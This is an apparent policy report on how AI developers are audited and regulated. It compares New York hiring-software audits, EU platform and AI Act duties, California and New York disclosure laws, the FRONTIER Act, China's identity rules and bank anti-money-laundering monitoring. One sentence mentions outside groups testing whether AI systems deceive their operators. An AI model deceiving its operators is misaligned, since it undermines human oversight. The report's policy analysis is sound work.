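An audit can't change what a company does if the company decides it doesn't need one. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers employers that use software to help choose whom to hire or promote. These employers must get an independent audit of the software for race and gender bias every year, publish the results, and tell applicants about the software in a notice posted with the job listing.

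Researchers from Cornell University, the Data & Society institute and Consumer Reports studied how the law was working, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. They had 155 students look for the required documents as job applicants would. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice, less than 5 percent in each case.

These low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used hiring software. Others may have used it but decided that the law didn't cover it, a decision the law largely leaves to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether a company is exempt or ignoring the rule. This is worse for enforcement than a high rate of proven violations would be, because officials wouldn't know which companies to investigate.

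The city agency that enforces the law didn't resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the agency's enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Fines of $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation won't deter employers that don't expect the agency to notice.

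Even if every employer had complied, hiring might not have become fairer, because the law requires employers to publish an audit but not to fix the problems it reveals. Guha and colleagues argue that lawmakers should ask whether following a rule is likely to reduce the harm substantially at a feasible cost. A law that only required AI developers to publish audits of their safeguards could likewise leave weaknesses unfixed.

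The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar weakness, although it applies to far larger companies. It requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and to pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they are following the act. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X published mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X or a closely related system.

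Another case suggests that a platform can report the same risk year after year without fixing it. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, some of which used AI to impersonate public figures. The risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can still respond, and it could be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover if the final decision goes against it.

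The finding doesn't show whether Meta's auditors missed the problem or reported it without result. Either way, several years of required assessments and audits didn't fix it. The Commission took more than two and a half years from opening its case to reach even a preliminary finding, and scammers could keep advertising in the meantime.

The Commission's suggested remedies include checking who is behind each advertisement and doing more to detect scams. A duty on the company would therefore lead it to monitor its customers more closely, and a similar duty might have the same effect on an AI developer.

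### Which lessons apply to AI misuse?

The schemes differ most in who chooses the assessor and in what happens after a bad result.

| Scheme | Who chooses the assessor | What can follow a bad result | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's trial rules | Researchers, at random | Fines, closure, or loss of water and power | 80% fewer false reports of compliance, 28% lower emissions |
| New York hiring audits | The employer or its software supplier | The law requires publication but no repair | 18 of 391 employers posted an audit, effect on bias unknown |
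| EU platform audits | The platform | A fine, after an investigation that can take years | Effect on harm unknown |
| AISI safeguard tests | The developer agrees to take part | The developer decides what to repair | Jailbreaks take longer to find, effect on misuse unknown |

Gujarat's method of assigning auditors would be fairly easy to copy, even though there are so few AI auditors. A developer might often get the same auditor, but it couldn't dismiss that auditor for an unwelcome report. The fee would have to cover the actual work of the audit, which in Gujarat meant paying nearly twice the usual price. Guha and colleagues also describe auditing as "effective but expensive".

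Rechecks should also work for AI audits. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the safeguard tests, and the regulator could base part of the auditors' pay on how closely their results matched the second team's. The second team would have to test the same version of the system. It should also run some new tests, because two auditors who use the same list of known attacks could agree perfectly and both miss the attack that criminals use.

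The biggest gap in current AI audits is the lack of penalties. Gujarat's factories had reason to fear an honest report because it went to a regulator that could shut them down. Under the voluntary White House accord, Desai writes, a developer's own staff deal with the risks an auditor finds, and a committee of its board oversees their response. Publicity may still put pressure on a famous company, but a developer with little reputation to lose could pay for an honest audit and then ignore it.

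The law also has to specify which systems the audit covers. Otherwise, a developer could leave out a risky product, as X left Grok out of its reports. A regulator could require developers to list every product that uses a model and explain why any are excluded, so that a missing audit would at least be visible.

The fall in emissions is the hardest result to apply to AI. A factory that treats its waste water reduces its own pollution, and an engineer can measure the change at the pipe. But a developer that improves its safeguards only makes misuse harder for other people, who can look for another weakness or another model. The Gujarat trial is therefore good evidence that AI audits could produce more honest reports and that developers would repair the faults a regulator punishes most heavily, but much weaker evidence that fewer people would be defrauded or hacked.

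## What do current AI laws and bills require?

Gujarat's audits worked partly because the regulator could cut off a factory's electricity after a bad report. Few AI laws back audits with penalties that strong. California and New York rely mainly on disclosure by the largest developers, while the European Union also requires testing and can impose heavy fines. China goes further on users, requiring companies to identify them. Bills in Congress and in California would require outside audits.

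Many of these laws and bills cover a model only if training it took more than a set number of operations, or individual computer calculations. The number of operations used in training is a rough guide to how capable the model is.

| Regime | Companies covered | What they must publish | Who checks | Must they monitor users? | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | A summary of the training data | The EU's AI Office, and outside evaluators under the voluntary code | No, but the code suggests ways to do it | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
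| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | A safety framework and a report on each new model | State officials receive reports, but there is no outside audit | No | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | A new state office, but no outside audit | No | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
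| China's rules on generative services | Companies that offer the services to the public in China | The service's intended users and uses | Government regulators | Yes, including identity checks | Warnings, fines or suspension | In force since 2023 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Model reports and, for larger companies, a framework and redacted audit reports | Outside auditors, plus licensed IVOs for the largest companies | No | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | In committee in the House |
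| Senate negotiators' draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Not settled | Disputed | Not settled | Not settled | No published text |
| California's AB 1 | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | A safety framework | Evaluators who work inside the companies | No such duty in published summaries | Stronger enforcement than SB 53 | Introduced on 7 December 2026 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | A plan for technical safety controls | An auditor the company hires | No | None | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

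### Disclosure in California and New York

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Large developers must write a safety framework, follow it and publish it on their websites, according to the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The framework covers "catastrophic" risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. About every three months, the largest developers must send that office a summary of the risks from their internal use of their models, according to a California Legislature analysis.

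SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. A company has to describe how it uses outside assessors, but no outsider has to compare its published framework with what its staff do. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's study of the law, explains that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could soon be useless, while waiting could leave people unprotected, so SB 53 makes companies disclose evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later. This is a reasonable start, but most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies.

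New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's SB 53 closely. Companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The act doesn't require an outside audit either. Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315.

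California has also adopted what the governor's office calls the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The new laws set up a system for certifying auditors. De Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* says the system's registry doesn't have to be fully working until 1 January 2029, so developers that hire an auditor in the next two years may have no certified ones to choose from.

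### Testing in Europe

The EU AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce any "systemic" risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group.

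Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but the act doesn't make developers hire an auditor. The office has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be 3 percent of that, or €1.5 billion.

The outside check comes from the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as one way for developers to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception could matter a good deal while evaluators are so scarce. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code,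 xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the act.

The code also covers users in more detail than either American law. Its examples of safeguards include filtering requests and answers, and giving access only to vetted users at first. Its examples of monitoring after release include analysing logs in ways that protect privacy and recording breaches of usage rules. A company can choose other methods, but it would have to explain to the AI Office why they work equally well.

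### Identity rules in China

Since January 2023, China's rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, images and sound, have required providers to verify each user's real identity, for instance with a mobile phone number or national identity number. Providers must not let unverified users publish material through the service. A phone number is usually enough because Chinese phone companies have to check a customer's identity before supplying one.

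A second set of rules, for generative AI services offered to the public, followed in August 2023. A provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activity must warn or restrict the user, or suspend or close the account. It must also keep records and report the matter to the authorities. An early draft repeated the identity requirement, but the final version instead requires a service agreement with each registered user. The deep synthesis rules still apply.

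China also regulates developers. A service that could influence public opinion needs a government security assessment, and its provider must register its algorithms. China therefore combines both strategies, but officials do the checking rather than independent auditors.

The effect of a duty to report illegal use depends on what the law prohibits. Chinese law prohibits fraud and hacking, but also content that undermines state power or harms the country's image, so the duty can expose dissidents as well as people who commit fraud. The authorities don't appear to have published figures on how much fraud or hacking the identity checks prevent. The rules therefore show that a government can require such checks for a mass-market chatbot, but not that the checks work.

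### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives that July. It has three tiers, and a company in a higher tier also has all the duties of the lower ones.

| Tier | Company's size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
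| Frontier developer | Any size, if it has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

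The yearly audit covers only whether a large developer follows its own framework. For a very large developer, the IVO also judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Under the bill's standard, the model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard will be hard to apply because an IVO might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of an engineered epidemic, and two honest assessors could disagree.

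IVO reports follow a stronger procedure than the voluntary assessments of 2026. The IVO sends its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, which gives the company less chance to press for softer wording. The company then has 14 days to explain what it will do about each fault, and the IVO has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate. The company must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, can order another assessment to check the findings, as the Gujarat researchers did when they repeated a fifth of the pollution readings.

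An IVO can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report faults. But the developer still chooses its own IVO, so the bill lacks the random assignment that probably helped in Gujarat. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects competition to reward good assessors because no developer wants a slow or incompetent one, but developers may not want a strict one either.

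The bill requires a company to describe how it will carry out the IVO's recommendations, but does not generally require it to carry them out. The Commerce Department could add that requirement by regulation, since the bill tells it to define when corrective action is mandatory. Otherwise, a very large developer could publish an unfavourable report and change little, as New York employers can with hiring audits. It would risk a government order only if the danger became imminent.

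The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model in response to an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last up to 90 days and could continue only if the Secretary made a new finding based on current facts. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who wilfully defied one could go to prison for up to ten years.

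Funding for the system is uncertain. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department centre that would have licensed the IVOs, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The FRONTIER Act authorises no comparable sum, although it lets the department charge developers for the cost of registration. It also drops the earlier draft's protection for whistleblowers and its higher fines for people who use AI to commit fraud. The earlier draft covered both developers and people who misuse AI, and the sponsors kept mainly the part about developers.

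### Who supports the bill and who objects

The sponsors argue in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that a single national standard would protect the public without subjecting developers to a "patchwork" of state rules, and that the bill's size thresholds would spare start-ups. Fathom, which has promoted IVOs in several states, supports the bill. OpenAI supports parts of it, and CBS News reported that this is the first time the company has backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. OpenAI would benefit from a single standard, but it would be one of the few companies that had to pay for an IVO.

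Some specialists who disliked the earlier draft prefer this one. King quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had judged the earlier draft harmful overall, as calling the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, more cautiously called it "meaningfully better" than its predecessor.

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some people in the industry disliked the earlier draft's "aggressive auditing regime". More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing how that draft overrode state laws. The sponsors responded by narrowing that provision. Under the new bill, states couldn't impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports.

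How much this would change existing law is disputable. King describes the provision as covering new state laws. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets, and the bill would stop states from enforcing such rules as well as adopting them. The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026 wanted states to remain free to go further than Congress, but the FRONTIER Act would prevent them from doing so on audits.

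The bill would move developer audits to the federal government but leave much of the law on users to the states. States could also still regulate deployers and require age checks to protect children.

King, who supports the bill, points out two gaps in its coverage. First, the higher tiers depend on both revenue and spending, so a company that had spent more than $10 billion but not yet sold anything would not be subject to the IVO. It would also not be subject to the yearly audit, because even a "large" developer needs $50 million in revenue. Second, the Commerce Department could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, the law will not cover some of those models.

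The bill went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. It will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors could introduce it again. If it became law, large developers would then have a year to hire their first auditors.

### Rival drafts in Washington

Three senators are negotiating a different bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The draft would place a duty of care on developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' reporting relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision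 in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

A duty of care is more flexible than a list of procedures because it can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when Congress passed the law. It is also less predictable, because a developer might learn what "reasonable" care required only after a regulator or court decided that the developer had done too little.

The senators disagree mainly about who should test the models. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts, while Cruz has spoken of "independent judges". Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, isn't part of the talks and published her own principles in October. She wants NIST, the government's standards institute, to set the rules, and both government and private testers to check models continuously, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety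 framework* (2026). A committee aide suggested that government experts would be suited to tests involving biological or nuclear weapons, and outside groups to testing whether AI systems deceive their operators. Stein and colleagues recommended a similar division of work.

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Under it, assessors would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only after persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court reviews the order after it is issued. Anthropic's approach would better protect developers from a mistaken order, which the company has reason to want after it had to withdraw Fable and Mythos in June. But a court case could take too long in a real emergency.

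Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They also objected to a clause that would override some state laws. Anthropic replied that the clause's wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite the clause. Because assessors would need no licence, a developer could more easily hire one with little experience or independence.

### Auditors inside the companies

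Without waiting for Congress, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act, on 7 December 2026. Secure AI Project and Encode AI are co-sponsoring the bill, according to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The bill would place outside auditors in major AI companies, according to Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. Washenko adds that it would apply to more companies than SB 53 and would also cover the development of models.

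AB 1 would rewrite SB 53. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes it as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement". It would lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, matching the EU's. The bill also provides for emergency shutdowns and a new state centre for AI preparedness.

Permanent evaluators could learn things a yearly auditor would miss, such as whether staff drop a safety check when a release is late. They could also grow too friendly with the people they assess, the danger Maurice Chiodo described. The published summaries focus on models and catastrophic incidents, so an evaluator might spend months in a company without examining how it bans fraudsters.

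The bill drew unusually strong support on its first day. The speaker of California's State Assembly is a co-author, and the state's attorney general is a co-sponsor. Mowshowitz lists several OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who welcomed it, speaking for themselves and not for their companies. He supports the bill but expects lawmakers to fix some technical problems. He also expects opponents to argue that such rules protect the leading developers from competition, but he thinks the bill would put those developers at a disadvantage.

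Lawmakers introduced other AI bills on the same day. One, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit how much computing power a developer can devote to certain work, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. The legislature begins its main work on 4 January 2027. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, California probably couldn't enforce AB 1's rule on evaluators, because the act would stop states from adding duties on some subjects, including outside audits.

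Massachusetts could act sooner. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the state Senate passed a provision in July 2026 requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The provision is part of a large economic development bill, and the House version has no equivalent. The bill will expire unless both chambers agree by 5 January 2027.

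### The White House accord

The voluntary accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 set no deadlines for its four commitments. In early December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on them. By 31 December, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance, Stan reported.

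The accord has the advantage of speed over every bill in Congress. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX could all have auditors before Congress votes on any of those bills. The press would also criticize a company that missed a public deadline, and a government that buys its products might do the same.

The accord has no penalty for a company that misses a deadline, hires a weak auditor or ignores the audit's findings, and it doesn't define what makes an auditor independent. Each company writes its own minimum standards, so a company could make compliance easier by setting them low. Consumer protection law, which predates the accord, might apply if a company lied to customers about its audit. Other developers, including Microsoft and Amazon, haven't signed the accord.

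Its commitments also concern model safety, so a company could keep all of them without identifying any users or checking whether its bans are fair.

### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI policy writer Dean Ball proposed a voluntary certification scheme for AI developers. The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers. To encourage developers to join, the scheme would bar people harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified developer's model from suing the developer for damages. Ball worked at the Foundation for American Innovation and has since joined OpenAI, which could benefit from such a rule.

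In the break-in example, the network's owner could still sue the thief but not the certified developer. Ball defends this trade by arguing that lawsuits are a poor way to set technical standards, because they take years, different courts may reach different conclusions, and judges and juries have little expertise in AI. A certifying body could update its standards faster, and developers would know in advance what they had to do. The plan would require more of developers than the White House's March 2026 framework, which would protect them from state penalties for other people's crimes without requiring a certificate.

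The main objection is that protection from lawsuits would give developers less reason to be careful. A certificate describes what a developer did up to a certain date. If its staff learned a month later that thieves had found a way past the filters, the developer might wait for the next review to fix the problem, whereas it would want to act quickly if it could be sued. The victim would also lose the only defendant with money, since the thief may be anonymous or abroad. Developers might look for the most lenient certifier, although the government would oversee the certifiers and could withdraw their authority.

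This objection is stronger the more developers already fear being sued. American courts haven't settled when a developer is liable for a customer's crime, so the threat may be weak. But it seems to have had some effect on OpenAI, which changed its rule on reporting users and added safeguards as the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits and public criticism grew. Under a broad version of Ball's plan, OpenAI might have gotten some of those claims dismissed at the start if it had been certified.

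A narrower protection would keep more of the incentive. Congress could let a certified developer use its certificate as evidence of reasonable care, unless the developer had ignored a danger it knew about or stopped following the certified procedures. Developers would then have to keep good records of what they knew and when, which would also help auditors.

The FRONTIER Act would bar lawsuits against a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This protection may be necessary, because a small firm could hardly insure itself against a disaster costing billions. But a careless IVO would risk only its licence and reputation. The developer would get no similar protection and could still be sued under ordinary law.

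### A partial duty to watch users

None of SB 53, the RAISE Act or the FRONTIER Act expressly requires a developer to identify its users, read their requests or ban them. They come closest to doing so in their definition of catastrophic risk, which includes helping someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would assess a company's "risk-monitoring" as well as its safeguards. The bill doesn't define that term, but an IVO could reasonably conclude that a company selling advanced biology tools to anonymous customers wasn't monitoring its risks well enough.

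A developer can also create the duty for itself. If it commits in its framework to verifying users who want help with hacking, SB 53 requires it to do so, and an auditor under the FRONTIER Act would check. Enforcing these commitments makes them more reliable but gives companies a reason to promise less. Only the very largest developers would face an IVO with the power to call a vague framework inadequate.

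Emergency orders could require developers to know more about their users. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model for "particular persons or categories of persons", or for particular purposes. A company that knew only its customers' email addresses couldn't carry out an order to exclude, for example, everyone without an approved employer. It would have to check identities quickly or withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did after the export-control directive. Some developers might collect identity documents in advance in case they receive such an order.

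Most of the misuse that companies find would still fall outside these laws. The break-in at a single company, the dating-app fraud and the Grok images would be very unlikely to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The Tumbler Ridge shooting killed or injured fewer than 50 people, and nothing in public accounts suggests that the shooter got the kind of help with weapons that the definition covers. A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 while doing little about ordinary crime, and an auditor would have no legal reason to object.

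In 2024, California considered a bill that would have combined customer checks and developer audits more directly. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to run know-your-customer checks, and proposed amendments would have required third-party audits of developers from 2028, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The checks would have covered customers training an advanced model, so they wouldn't have identified a thief asking a chatbot for help. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts whose work led to SB 53, according to the committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

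The FRONTIER Act would also affect users' privacy in a way its sponsors' summary doesn't mention. Auditors and IVOs could demand all records "reasonably necessary" for their work, which might include conversations. Companies could impose security rules to protect trade secrets and remove personal information from the published reports, but the bill doesn't limit how much personal information the assessors may read. A clause limiting them to samples without names would better protect users' privacy and still let assessors check whether a company catches people who misuse its AI.

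## What happened when other industries had to check their customers?

Few laws outside China force AI companies to watch their users, so the best evidence about compulsory monitoring comes from other industries. American banks have had to keep records on their customers since 1970, and American drug distributors have had to report suspicious orders since 1971. Companies that make DNA to order also screen their buyers, mostly by choice. The results have depended heavily on whether anyone verified that the companies were monitoring their customers properly.

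### What banks have to do

American banks have to verify the identity of anyone who opens an account. They then have to monitor the account, usually with software that looks for transactions that don't fit the customer. If a bank finds a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more, it generally has to send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. It must also report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, whether or not they look suspicious. Police and other agencies can search both kinds of report, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

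In *Anti-Money Laundering*, Judge and Kashyap (2024) describe the history of banks' anti-money-laundering duties as a "largely one-way ratchet". At first Congress required only records and reports of large sums. It made money laundering a crime in 1986, during the campaign against illegal drugs. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it imposed customer checks that banks had long resisted.

Government examiners also inspect the bank itself, which must appoint a compliance officer and arrange independent tests of its controls. From 2015 to 2018, examiners cited about 23 percent of the banks they supervised each year for violations, according to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). Only a small percentage of the violations involved weaknesses in a bank's overall compliance programme. No American AI company faces routine government inspections of how it monitors users.

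Supervision is much weaker outside the banks. As banks looked more closely at transactions, launderers had more reason to use money transfer shops and similar businesses. Congress extended the rules to those businesses in 1994, but Judge and Kashyap report that the Internal Revenue Service, which examines them, is far less effective than bank regulators.

### Thirteen thousand suspicious activity reports a day

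Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That is about 13,000 suspicious activity reports a day, compared with just over 60,000 in all of 1996. Some of the growth comes from requiring more kinds of business to report, and some may come from more fraud or better software. But banks also have good reason to report when in doubt, because they can be fined for missing a report but rarely for filing a needless one.

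Investigators use the reports. In the 2025 fiscal year, almost 89 percent of the tax agency's criminal investigations had a report linked to the main suspect, but only 11.7 percent began with one, according to IRS (2026). But GAO found that in 2023, law enforcement agencies opened less than 3 percent of the cash reports that businesses had filed over the previous ten years.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, compared 28.7 million reports of all kinds with the 5,957 people the FBI arrested in cases tied to them, and calculated a success rate of 0.02 percent. That comparison is unfair because the FBI is only one of 464 agencies that can search the reports, and a cash report isn't an accusation. Cato makes a better argument that if most reports become useful only after the police already suspect someone, the police could get a warrant for the bank's records instead.

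The same argument would favour letting the police obtain AI conversations with a warrant over making companies report users. But a warrant wouldn't have helped before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because the police didn't know there was a conversation to ask for.

### What the checks cost

GAO estimated that the 11 banks it studied each spent between about $14,000 and $21 million on compliance in 2018. Compliance made up about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest. Identity checks and reporting each accounted for more than a quarter of compliance spending. A small AI deployer, such as the software firm in the break-in example, would probably also spend a larger share of its operating expenses on compliance than a large one.

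Worldwide figures are much rougher. Judge and Kashyap cite a survey by LexisNexis, which sells compliance software, that put the cost of financial crime compliance at $274 billion in 2022.

Customer checks also harm some customers. Banks sometimes close accounts or refuse business because the risk of a fine outweighs the profit, which the industry calls "de-risking". Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, notes that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank recognise this as a problem for poorer countries. AI companies have a similar incentive, since investigating a doubtful subscriber may cost more than losing one.

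Banks can't tell customers that they have filed a suspicious activity report. But Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that American regulators confirmed in September 2026 that banks may tell a customer they restricted an account because of suspected fraud, and may ask where the money came from. That would be more explanation than some Claude users say they got when they were suspended after showing a Russian passport.

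### How much criminal money do banks stop?

Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that the worldwide anti-money-laundering system affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes his figures of about $3 billion intercepted each year, out of $3 trillion in criminal funds, and $300 billion in compliance costs. Judge and Kashyap cite other tiny estimates, 0.2 percent from the United Nations' drugs and crime office and 1.1 percent from Europol, the EU's police agency.

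All these percentages depend on estimates of how much money criminals make. Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018), in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?*, had already warned that no credible estimate exists of the total amount laundered. Pol accepts that the data are poor and that his findings can't be definitive. Still, his total would have to be wrong by a huge factor to change his conclusion. If criminals made only a third as much as he assumed, the authorities would be intercepting 0.3 percent of it.

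A more serious objection is that seizures are the wrong measure. Judge and Kashyap point out that a system that deterred most launderers would have little left to seize. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) argues that the controls work partly by forcing criminals into expensive workarounds, which act like a tax on crime.

Research shows little sign that bank monitoring prevents money laundering, though it plausibly could. Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, reviewed the evidence and found none that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. They did find that the system helps the police pursue criminal enterprises. Judge and Kashyap consider the system clearly better than having no rules, though far from what it could be.

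This should lower expectations for AI proposals based on banking, such as the plan by Feldman and colleagues for biological tools. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that companies renting out computing power run similar checks on their customers. Feldman and colleagues point out that payment systems handle enormous numbers of transactions despite the checks. That is good evidence that customers will tolerate identity checks, but not that the checks stop dangerous people.

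Banks and governments do better when victims report the crime. In fiscal year 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in stolen funds through FinCEN's Rapid Response Program. Foreign partners froze half of it, and victims got $95.5 million back. AI companies could also make it easier for victims to report a scam chatbot or a stolen API key.

### TD Bank

In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to violate the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law on bank monitoring. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) reports that the bank didn't monitor 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Senior executives had kept the budget flat while profits and risks grew, and the bank had launched new products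 without making sure its monitoring covered them.

Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts between 2019 and 2023. One deposited large amounts of cash and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 so they would keep processing it. Five employees helped another network by issuing dozens of ATM cards. People inside the bank knew about the problem, and one manager emailed another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL," Fortune (2024) reported. More than $5 billion passed through accounts after the bank decided to close them.

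Federal regulators and the bank's own auditors had repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring system, but the bank barely changed it between 2014 and 2022. It paid $3.1 billion in penalties, including a record sum to the Justice Department, and had to accept an independent monitor for three years.

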